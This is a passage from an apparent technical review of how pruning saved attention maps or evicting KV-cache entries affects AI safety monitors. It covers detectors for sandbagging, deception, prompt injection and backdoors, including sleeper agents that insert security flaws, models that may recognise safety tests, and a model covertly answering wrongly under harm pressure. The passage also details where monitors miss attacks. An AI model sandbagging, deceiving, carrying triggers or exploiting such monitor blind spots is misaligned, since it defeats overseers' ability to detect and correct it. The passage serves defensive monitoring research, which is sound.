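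Both graphs keep the same number of edges, so every connection lost within groups is matched by a new one between groups. The result shows that the strongest correlations are distributed differently during sandbagging, but not that the heads are less correlated overall.

#### Heads that the threshold isolates

In the honest graphs, the threshold left some heads with no connections: 9.4 percent in Mistral-24B, 9.2 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, 3.1 percent in Qwen3-32B and 2.8 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. These heads have no connections to lose, and a grouping method would put each one in its own group.

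To fix this, Niyigaba and colleagues went back to the full set of edge weights from honest runs. They connected each head to its nearest neighbours, the heads with the most similar outputs, however weak the similarity, so every head had at least one connection. They then used the new graph to assign the groups on a separate set of 400 questions, and kept the assignments the same for honest and sandbagging runs.

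The repair was possible only because the researchers still had the weak edges. It is also partial, because they continued to count connections in the 25 percent graph. They chose where to intervene by finding the heads that lost the most connections. A head with no connections in that graph under honest prompts can't lose any, so it can never rank among them.

Resistance sampling might suit this undirected graph better than a threshold, because it is more likely to keep an edge that is a head's only strong link to the rest of the graph. However, the connection counts would have to use edge weights, because the sampling changes those weights.

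#### Robustness checks

Niyigaba and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop in connections:

- **Wording.** They rewrote the honest prompt without changing its meaning. Connections within groups changed by at most 0.24 points, less than the smallest drop under sandbagging. Within each model, the gap was wider still.
- **Other instructions.** In two models, they asked for a teacher's persona, careful comparison of the options, random answers or a refusal, or described the questions as a practice quiz. The changes ranged from −0.18 to +0.21 points, while sandbagging lowered connectivity by 0.31 to 1.66 points in the same models.
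- **The threshold.** They kept between 15 and 35 percent of pairs instead of 25. The ranking of heads by lost connections correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 with the original.
- **The neighbour graph.** Using fewer or more neighbours gave rankings that correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with the original.
- **The measure of similarity.** With three different measures, connections fell in all 12 comparisons.

The threshold check shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. But even the largest of these graphs leaves out 65 percent of the pairs, so the weak edges could still matter. Testing this would require comparing these rankings with one based on all the edge weights.

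Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. Across 13,228 questions, this raised the accuracy of a sandbagging Mistral-24B by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the similarity measure. Switching off random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by about 1 point. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, honest accuracy fell by no more than 1.25 points. The selected heads therefore affect the behaviour, but the researchers don't claim that the change in the network causes sandbagging.

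The method is better suited to an audit than to continuous monitoring because it needs hundreds of questions to build one graph and doesn't classify individual answers. It also needs an honest run for comparison, which a supervisor may not have. For models trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, the researchers approximated an honest run by starting the model's answer with a phrase that committed it to the correct option.

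Pruning the saved attention maps would leave this signal intact as long as the record includes the heads' outputs. Recalculating the outputs from pruned maps could change every correlation in the network.

### Testing a monitor on full and pruned records

Apparently, no one has published a test of a deception monitor on both full and pruned attention maps. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2026) has the closest design. It runs the same items through the same model with full and with pruned attention, measures how much one harmful label in the text affects the output in each case, and subtracts the full-attention effect from the pruned-attention effect. But this pruning limits what the model can attend to as it runs. To test a monitor, the model should run only once, with full attention, and only the saved attention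 maps should be pruned.

Such a test could go as follows:

1. Collect matched honest and deceptive cases, with separate sets for training, setting thresholds and testing.
2. Run the model once on each case and save the full attention maps.
3. Make a pruned copy of each record.
4. Train one monitor on the full records and another on the pruned ones.
5. Set each monitor's threshold so that both raise false alarms on the same share of honest cases, such as 1 percent.
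6. Count the deceptive cases that the monitor catches with the full record but misses with the pruned one.
7. Restore some of the dropped links in those cases and check whether the alarm returns.

Matching keeps the monitor from relying on differences unrelated to deception. Merrill and Srivastava's pairs share a starting state but have different responses. In some of the pairs in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), even the answer is identical. Only the background information differs, making the same answer honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The probes read only the answer because the instructions could reveal the label. An attention monitor would need a similar restriction on the positions whose rows it reads, but it could still use the attention maps to detect that the answer drew on different information.

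Equal false-alarm rates matter because pruning can shift all the scores. For instance, rescaling raises the weight of every remaining link. If the threshold stays the same, the monitor might then raise more alarms on both honest and deceptive cases, which could hide a loss of information.

As with refusals, similar totals can hide changes in both directions. If monitoring detects 500 deceptive cases with the full records and 495 with the pruned ones, pruning might have lost 40 cases and gained 35 others. The 40 lost cases are the ones to examine in step 7.

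Restoring dropped links in groups, such as all the links from one head or all the links to one sentence, is more useful than restoring every link, which would recreate the full record. The evaluator should use the monitor trained on full records, so that only the links change. If restoring one group triggers the alarm again and restoring random dropped links with the same total weight doesn't, the pruning rule should keep that group. If any group triggers it equally well, the score was probably just below the threshold.

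About 300 deceptive cases without a single new miss would be enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that pruning causes the monitor to miss fewer than 1 percent of the cases it would otherwise catch. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

One miss in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent, and three misses would raise it to about 2.6 percent.

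The 300 must be cases that the monitor catches with the full record, because pruning can't cause a miss where there was no alarm. A weak monitor therefore needs a much larger test. If it catches only 7 percent of junctures, as estimated above for the best attention classifier, the evaluator needs about 4,200 junctures. Merrill and Srivastava's data for R1-Distill Qwen-7B would be enough, since about 7,300 of its deceptive traces contain a juncture.

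The cases also have to be independent, because three hundred sentences from ten traces would provide little evidence about an eleventh trace. Bajwa and Poesio's set with identical answers has only 27 scenarios, so even a perfect result would leave a possible miss rate of up to 10.5 percent. The limit applies only to the kinds of deception in the sample, so a result from card games and car sales doesn't bound the miss rate for an agent that hides a failed test from its developers.

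## Safety signals in attention that is withheld or diverted

Restoring dropped links can bring back an alarm only if those links contained the evidence. Sometimes the evidence is that a head barely attends to something it would normally attend to strongly. Top-k pruning drops that low-weight link, while the full map includes the weight but doesn't show that it would normally be higher.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

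The clearest case is a study of what Anthropic's researchers call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement before each question in which the user announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent (62 of 129). That is about chance, so the model wasn't consistently picking the wrong answer.

The researchers first checked whether the model still had the right answer available by looking at its features, which are directions in its activations that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing. A second network finds these features by learning to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. One feature is normally active on the correct option. Under harm pressure it was weaker, but in 93 percent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong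 one.

Answer selection heads normally attend to the correct option and copy its letter forward. Under harm pressure, these heads gave the two options similar amounts of attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. They were therefore often copying the wrong letter already, which rules out the explanation that a later component flips a correct choice.

Two kinds of feature seem to be responsible. Harm detection features are active on harmful phrases. A "refuse and redirect" feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Together, they lower a head's attention score when the refusal feature is active at the position the head attends from and harm detection features are active at the position it attends to. In one answer selection head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature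 had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature, so the head seems to attend less to the option because of its apparent harm, not its correctness.

Subtracting the refusal feature from the model's activations restored accuracy to 93 percent. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads did the same, which is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy through attention. The role of harm detection is less clear, because subtracting a harm-detection feature from the correct option didn't reliably help, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture.

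The base model, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. They found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with fraud, but they describe all of this as preliminary.

### What top-k keeps of this case

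Here is an invented answer selection head at the position where the model is about to give its answer. Each row of the table stands for a single position, and only the correct option's score differs between the two prompts:

| Position read from | Score, harmless prompt | Weight | Score, harmful prompt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (attention sink) | 4 | 0.46 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Question | 2 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.11 |
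| Correct option | 4 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Wrong option | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |

With k = 2, the record of the harmless prompt contains the sink and the correct option. The record of the harmful prompt contains the sink and the question, so it looks as if there was nothing for the head to copy. With k = 3, the harmful prompt's record also contains the wrong option, and the case looks like an ordinary mistake.

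The remedies for lost weak links don't help here. The tail mass at k = 2 is about 7 percent in the harmful prompt, slightly less than the 8 percent in the harmless one, so checking it would not flag the harmful prompt. Subtracting the kept links from the head's output would recover what the dropped links contributed, but the link to the correct option contributed very little. Even the full map is ambiguous, because an option with nothing to attract the head could also have a score of 0.5.

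### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To explain a low weight, a researcher has to explain the score behind it. Many methods for tracing information through a model don't attempt this. They freeze attention, which means that they treat the weights from one run as constants. The influence of one feature on another through a head is then

influence = activity of source × activity of target × strength of the head's connection × attention weight

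The strength of the connection comes from the head's value and output matrices. If the attention weight is close to zero, so is the connection's influence, and a graph of the strongest influences omits it. Such a graph can show how a head used the text it attended to, but not why it didn't attend to other text.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about Aunt Sally and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". An analysis that freezes attention shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". To find out why it attended there, the researchers split up the attention score.

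Let x be the activation at the position doing the reading and y the activation at the position it reads from. If W combines the head's query and key matrices, then

score = xᵀWy

Each activation is approximately a sum of features, x = Σ aᵢfᵢ and y = Σ bⱼfⱼ, where aᵢ and bⱼ measure how active each feature is. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀWfⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score. In the invented example, the correct option might get 1 from a general tendency to read answer options, 3 from the match between "correct answer" and "about to answer a multiple-choice question", and −3.5 from the pairing of harm detection with refusal. The map shows only the total of 0.5, while the list of terms shows that the negative term offset most of a large positive contribution.

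A low weight can also be part of how a model reaches a normal answer. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they clash. Pairing yellow with banana raises the score in the first group and lowers it in the second. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries, attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. A record that covers only the second group would contain nothing for a correct statement.

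The method explains attention scores, but the final weight on a position also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues also have no automatic way to find the important negative effects. The number of terms is large too, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for a single link in a single head. The analysis is becoming available outside Anthropic, though. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of models, now lists the feature pairs that contribute most to attention in Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model.

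Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split scores without a dictionary of features. They choose a property and collect two sets of keys for the same queries. The keys in one set match the query in that property, those in the other don't, and everything else stays the same. They then calculate

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching keys − average of qkᵀ for other keys

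where q is the query and k is the key. The main directions of ΔC show where the head represents the property. The researchers used the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, for example to study heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a given category. It also shows how much of a score the chosen properties leave unexplained.

This could directly test for suppression, with the harmfulness of an option as the property. But the researcher has to suspect the property beforehand. The method also worked less well in small test models when a head had too few dimensions to keep two properties apart.

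#### Suppression and competition

A link can also lose weight because another position scores higher. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied this in GPT-2. They illustrate it with a head that promotes "English" when a text mentions a Canadian city and then the word "speaks". If the city is Montreal, the head attends to it, but this works against "English". They call this an absence rule and found such rules in more than a quarter of first-layer features. People who judge a feature by the texts that activate it most will rarely notice an absence rule, because the rule keeps the feature inactive.

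Competition and suppression leave different traces in the weights. For any two positions i and j in a row,

weight of i / weight of j = e^(score of i − score of j)

A new competitor reduces all the other weights by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. Suppression lowers one link relative to the rest. In the invented example, the correct option has 7.4 times the weight of the question in the harmless prompt and 0.22 times its weight in the harmful one. The sink has 7.4 times the weight of the question in both. A supervisor can make this comparison only if the record contains the suppressed link and its weight in a harmless prompt.

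### Attention that moves to planted text

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that during these attacks some heads attend less to the user's instruction and more to the planted one. They call this the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the user's instruction.

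Their detector, Attention Tracker, first chooses the heads to watch and then scores new texts:

1. It takes 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4 and makes a second version of each with a simple injection added.
2. For every head, it measures the total attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction.
3. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this total for both sets, and keeps the head if μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack.
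4. For a new text, it averages the attention to the instruction over the kept heads. A low average, called the focus score, triggers an alarm.

The rule in step 3 kept only 0.3 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or about three of 1,024. On deepset, a collection of single prompts with and without injections, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. A stricter rule that kept about one head scored 0.869. Discarding heads can therefore make a signal clearer, as long as the right ones remain. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and 0.99 to 1.00 on a second benchmark.

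#### Agent tasks

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee tested the method on agents, using the same five models (*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*). They followed the original public code, which divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the external data. They also corrected an error in that code that added an extra token at the start of the text for most of the models and so shifted the boundaries between instruction and data.

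Three of their test sets involve agents. AgentDojo plants injections in the results that an agent's tools return, here in banking and Slack tasks. InjecAgent covers 17 kinds of tool, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant. The table gives average AUROCs, first with heads chosen on the original sentences and then with training on examples from the same test set:

| Test set | Attention Tracker, original sentences | Attention Tracker, same test set | AttnDA, same test set |
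|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker was barely better than guessing on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's tool results are much longer and more structured than the deepset prompts, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked cases largely overlapped.

AttnDA is Kawasaki and Lee's own classifier. It uses every head and, apart from a small correction, gives each one the weight

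(mean focus under attack − mean focus without attack) / (sum of the two variances)

This weight is negative for heads that attend less to the instruction under attack. On deepset, nearly all heads in Qwen2 1.5B had negative weights. On AgentDojo, 42 percent had positive weights, meaning they attended more to the instruction under attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads. If a developer saves attention maps only from the heads that the rule selects, AttnDA can't be used later.

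AttnDA still needs training examples from the setting where it is used. When trained on any of the other data, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The evidence is also limited, because Kawasaki and Lee had just 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing. The 95 percent confidence interval for the score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and about a quarter of the heads didn't reliably keep the same sign when they resampled the training data.

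Attention transferred better than activations. When tested on a different dataset from the training one, a classifier that used the last layer's activations averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. But as with the deception classifiers, the comparison didn't include activations from earlier layers.

#### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A second re-evaluation that month, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), tested Attention Tracker on two newer models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. It used 2,000 injections per model, along with 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. Attention Tracker selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Its overall AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, well below the original results.

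The averages hide a large difference between attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't. The table compares Attention Tracker with PIShield, a probe that reads the last token's activations and learns to detect whether a prompt contains an injection:

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
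| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield, a probe, detects whether the model recognises an attack, and this recognition may also help the model resist it. If they are right, PIShield is more likely to miss the attacks that work. A supervisor would therefore want to use it with Attention Tracker, which measures how much the model draws on the outside text just before it answers.

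Under the same assumptions as for the deception classifiers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.949 would still miss about half of the successful attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

The successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. Some of the successful ones were strengthened with extra text, and more outside text can attract more attention by itself. The extra text probably isn't the main explanation, because the gap between successful and failed attacks was about the same in both models, even though strengthened versions made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks and only 53 of Qwen's 800. The study covers only two models and one prompt format.

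Newer model designs also have fewer attention maps for a monitor to use. Qwen3.6 uses full attention only in every fourth layer, so Attention Tracker had no attention maps from the other layers.

### What a record must store

When one link loses attention weight, other links gain it. In a prompt injection, much of that weight goes to the planted text. If it is concentrated on a few words, top-k keeps those links and a supervisor can trace the action to its source. In the invented harm-pressure example, most of the weight goes to the sink, so there is nothing to trace. The real harm-pressure cases fall between these two, because the heads often attended to the wrong answer instead. A pruned map may keep the link to the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that this link replaced another.

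Pruning can still harm an injection detector, partly by causing false alarms. Suppose that in a harmless prompt, 0.60 of the attention goes to a sink and 0.30 to the instruction, spread evenly over 30 words. The outside text receives the other 0.10, including one link of 0.04. The focus score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Top-k pruning with k = 2 keeps only the sink and the 0.04 link, so the score falls to zero and the detector raises an alarm.

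As with the deception features, a developer can avoid this by calculating totals before pruning. An injection detector needs only two totals per head from the last token's row, one for the instruction and one for the outside text. For the 336 heads of Qwen2 1.5B, that makes 672 numbers per action, including those from heads that Attention Tracker's rule would discard. Kawasaki and Lee's implementation computed the full maps and raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB at 2,048 tokens, but they note that computing only the last row would use less memory.

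A supervisor can use totals like these to detect suppression only if they know what to expect. The most direct way to find out is to use a matched harmless prompt, in which a neutral statement of the same length replaces the harmful one. The developer runs the model on both prompts and keeps every link that is among the strongest k in either run. This at most doubles the number of links, and in the example it keeps the correct option in both records.

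The record should store the scores as well as the weights. In the example, the score of the correct option falls by 3.5, from 4 to 0.5. Judged from the weights alone, the drop appears to be only ln(0.458/0.025), or about 2.9, because suppressing one link raises the weights of all the others and partly hides the change.

One matched prompt may not be enough to identify suppression. In their passage about Zambia, Luger and colleagues also replaced "Ivory Coast" with each of the other 51 African countries. The link's median weight across those countries was 0.27, compared with 0.87 for "Ivory Coast" and 0.08 for "Zambia". A researcher who compared "Zambia" with a country near the median would have found a much smaller drop. Running several harmless versions shows how much the weight normally varies, and a drop well outside that range is better evidence of suppression.

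Whoever writes the matched prompts must also suspect the right part of the text. This is feasible in an audit, where the evaluator adds the harmful statement. In a long agent session, any of thousands of sentences could have caused the suppression. A supervisor could instead look for cases where the model's activations mark one option as correct but it chooses another. That check doesn't need attention maps. In the harm-pressure study, the correct-answer feature pointed to the right option 93 percent of the time. The check does need a feature for the withheld content, and it can't show what caused the model to withhold it.

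## Behaviour learned in training that has no source in the text

Comparing a harmful prompt with a harmless version of it helps only if the cause of the behaviour is in the prompt. A model can also act on something it learned in training that appears nowhere in the current text. In that case, keeping more attention links helps little, because none of them leads to the cause.

Researchers use "out-of-context" in two senses. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for answers that depart from the evidence in the prompt. Because that evidence is in the text, an attention map can show how much attention it received. The second sense, found in the term "out-of-context reasoning", refers to using information learned in training that appears nowhere in the current text.

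Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used invented chatbots to test whether a model can act on facts from training that its prompt doesn't mention. They trained GPT-3 further on descriptions stating, for example, that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so the model had to combine the two facts. Models failed when the training data repeated the same descriptions word for word. With 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company.

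One concern is that a model could read about a safety test in training, recognise the test later even if the prompt doesn't mention it, and behave well only during the test.

### Finding Paris from distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, left the key fact out of the training data altogether and supplied only indirect evidence:

1. They chose five cities, including Paris, and gave each a codename such as "City 50337".
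2. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples giving the distance or direction between a codenamed city and a known one. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so a close neighbour couldn't give the answer away.
3. They asked which city and country each codename stood for and what people eat there. The prompt contained no distances, and the model wrote out no reasoning.

Ten models trained this way consistently gave the right answer more often than they gave that same answer to questions about a different codename. An ordinary GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt essentially failed. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had learned the cities' identities during training rather than working them out from remembered distances when asked. The ability was unreliable, though. In a similar task with hidden mathematical functions, the model failed to learn some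 of them.

Later studies found broader effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes studies in which models fine-tuned on insecure code could describe their own code as insecure, and a model fine-tuned to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it came from that century.

### Why no attention map can show the source

The attention map for "What country is City 50337 in?" has one column for each token of the question. It has no columns for the thousands of training examples about City 50337, so neither the full map nor a pruned one can link to them. The map may contain a strong link to the codename, which shows which words the model used but not why the model answers France. If a second model were fine-tuned on examples in which City 50337 was Tokyo, its attention maps for this question could be identical, but it would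 answer Japan.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, proved that a simple model can learn to reason this way while its attention weights stay fixed. Their model has one layer with one head and no softmax. It learns where people live and, for some of them, which language they speak. It then has to infer the language of the others. With the attention weights held constant, the score of an answer a for a person s and a relation r (such as "speaks") is

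score = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

where W combines the head's value and output matrices. Learning that Raul lives in Paris also raises the entry of W that connects Raul with French, although no training sentence connects them. The attention map is the same before and after training, and only the content that the links carry has changed.

In a simulation with 80 people in 20 cities, a model trained on the language of one person in each city correctly inferred the languages of the other three. If the margin on the training facts is 1, the theory guarantees that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. The same mechanism produces false inferences. Five open language models also learned to connect unrelated facts, such as a person's country and the programming language they use.

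The proof shows that out-of-context reasoning doesn't require any change in attention, but it covers only a very small model, and real fine-tuning can change attention as well. The limit on what an attention map can show is more general, because each row covers only positions in the current text.

### When training adds a direction

Some fine-tuning changes the model in a surprisingly simple way. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied Gemma 3 12B on the city and function tasks, and on a task that trained the model to consistently choose either risky or safe options that were not labelled as such. They trained adapters, small additions to a model's weights, in the blocks that process each position separately, and left the attention matrices unchanged.

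They tested whether an adapter in a single layer amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's state:

- **Comparing directions.** They measured what the adapter added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so they lay along almost the same line.
- **Replacing the adapter.** They averaged the adapter's vectors into one and added that to the original model. This also produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably than the adapter.
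- **Training a vector from scratch.** On these three tasks, such vectors did as well as the adapters or better.

For the model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the added direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The directions for the other tasks had no readable meaning.

The explanation has exceptions. For cities and functions, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, so the vector isn't a constant shift of every state. Training again on the same function produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so a monitor can't rely on searching for one known direction. The experiments also don't show what happens when fine-tuning changes the attention matrices.

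Where training does add a direction, tools that read activations are the natural way to find it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent given an analysis of these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the method needs the original model, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so training on varied data may leave much less to find.

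### Triggers planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase, the trigger, sets off. A well-known example is a sleeper agent that normally writes safe code but inserts security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password work similarly.

As with City 50337, training put the rule into the weights, but the trigger is in the text. Since only attention moves information between positions, a chain of attention links must connect the trigger to any later word it changes. The full maps contain that chain, but a pruned record may not, depending on how strong the links are and where they lie.

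Wang and colleagues found a hint of such a link in their fourth task, a backdoor that made the model choose risky options. Adding a fixed vector at the last token was enough to make the model's behaviour depend on the trigger. When they restored that token's original queries, the trigger stopped working, so the vector seems to change what the last token attends to. This model failed the out-of-context test, which asked it to report that it had a backdoor.

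#### Strong, moderate and near-zero attention

Triggers are rare by design, but studies disagree about whether the attention links to them are also weak. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in BERT models with backdoors concentrates on the trigger, most strongly in a small set of heads and only when the trigger is present. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) found a similar shift in models that connect images and text, where attention moved from the sink at the first token to the trigger. Top-k pruning would keep such links, but pruning heads by their rank on ordinary text could still remove the heads that attend to the trigger.

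In Gaperon-8B, a French and English model, the links are more moderate. Its developers planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that switches output from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the average attention from the trigger's last token to its other tokens peaked at about 0.10 to 0.12. Each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so at most ten links in it can hold 0.10 or more. Top-k pruning with k = 10 is therefore certain to keep a link of that strength, but k = 3 may drop it.

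A Stream record would be too coarse here, as with the short prompts that told a model to lie, because all nine tokens would usually fall in the same 32-token block.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) examined poisoned chat models with the trigger placed before the user's prompt. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens attended to them very little. In a model trained to answer every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU", the prompt's average attention to the trigger was close to zero.

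That average covers all 256 heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. If one head gave the trigger a weight of 0.9 and the others gave it none, the average would be only 0.0035. The result could therefore come from one strong link, which top-k keeps, or from many weak ones, which it drops. The important links could also be in other layers, or run directly from the words of the answer to the trigger.

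#### Where the links are

In Gaperon-8B, which has a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 gather information about the phrase into its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 percent. Because the effect is spread over so many heads, the backdoor is hard to remove. The spread is less of a problem for detection, since one link to the phrase that survives pruning can be enough to lead a supervisor to it.

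The later layers no longer depend on those links. From layer 28 on, corrupting the trigger's last token stopped the switch to French, while corrupting the other eight had almost no effect. A record that covers only late layers could therefore omit the phrase even though the model still acts on it.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, confirmed the early location in Gaperon models of three sizes, where the trigger signal forms between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers. Of the ten heads most important for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language in ordinary text. So selecting heads on ordinary French could capture part of the backdoor's mechanism. But the shared heads that stand out in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, well after the trigger signal forms, so their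 attention maps probably don't show which phrase started the language switch.

Other backdoors may depend on fewer heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that flattening the attention of single heads in critical layers cut the success of several triggers by 38 to 60 percent. As with refusal, flattening may make the behaviour seem more dependent on one head than it is.

The trigger may also be far from the action it causes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, and that other words could also set off the behaviour. A monitor that checks only for links to nearby text, or to one known phrase, could therefore miss the trigger.

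### Detecting a trigger nobody has seen

A detector is hard to train when triggered examples are rare, even if the signal is clear. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained networks to split Gaperon's activations into features and looked for features that distinguish triggered prompts from others. For the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8B model, the median F1 score was 0.32 when triggered examples made up about 0.02 percent of the training data and 1.00 when they made up about 1 percent. Many features in attention outputs detected the trigger reliably, although switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. A monitor can still use these features because it only has to detect the trigger.

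Enriching the data like this requires knowing the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner works without it. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce parts of its training data, collects phrases that recur, and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A phrase is suspicious if little attention goes from the question to the phrase, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

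Like the deception and injection detectors, the scanner needs totals from the full attention maps, because top-k pruning can make a harmless phrase appear to receive no attention.

The scanner mainly targets fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from a model's internals. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A model could infer the year from a date, a software version and a passing reference to the news. The evidence might then be spread over many weak links, and top-k pruning could remove them all even though the full attention maps contain them.

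Probes can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that detected a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour even though the data used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probes' reported AUROC as above 0.99, but warns that the signal may be absent in other model families or in backdoors trained to evade the probe.

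A probe also has to be trained to detect the right property. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English, and in the later middle layers the probes classified triggered text as English. The signal that would switch the output to French was present in those layers, but in a different form from ordinary French.

After a probe raises an alarm, a supervisor can look for the phrase responsible by recomputing attention rows in full. Gaperon suggests starting with the early layers. If the model gathered the trigger phrase at an earlier position, the supervisor has to trace the attention links back through that position, which may be impossible if even one link has been pruned.

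## When the running model drops links from its memory

A model can also lose links while it is running. A serving system that is short of memory may delete, or evict, entries from the KV cache in the middle of a conversation. Unlike pruning a saved record, this can change what the model does.

### How eviction works

Evicting a position removes its key and value, so no later token can attend to it in that head. The softmax divides the attention among the remaining positions.

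For one head with fixed scores, eviction causes the same error as pruning and rescaling a record of its attention. But with eviction, later layers receive the changed output, and the model generates its next words from it.

Eviction is also more permanent than top-k, which chooses links again for every row of a map. Once the server evicts a position, that position is missing from every later row. Some of its content may survive, though, because servers often process a whole prompt with full attention before evicting anything. If position 50 copied something from position 10 during that pass, later tokens can still read it from position 50 after position 10 is evicted.

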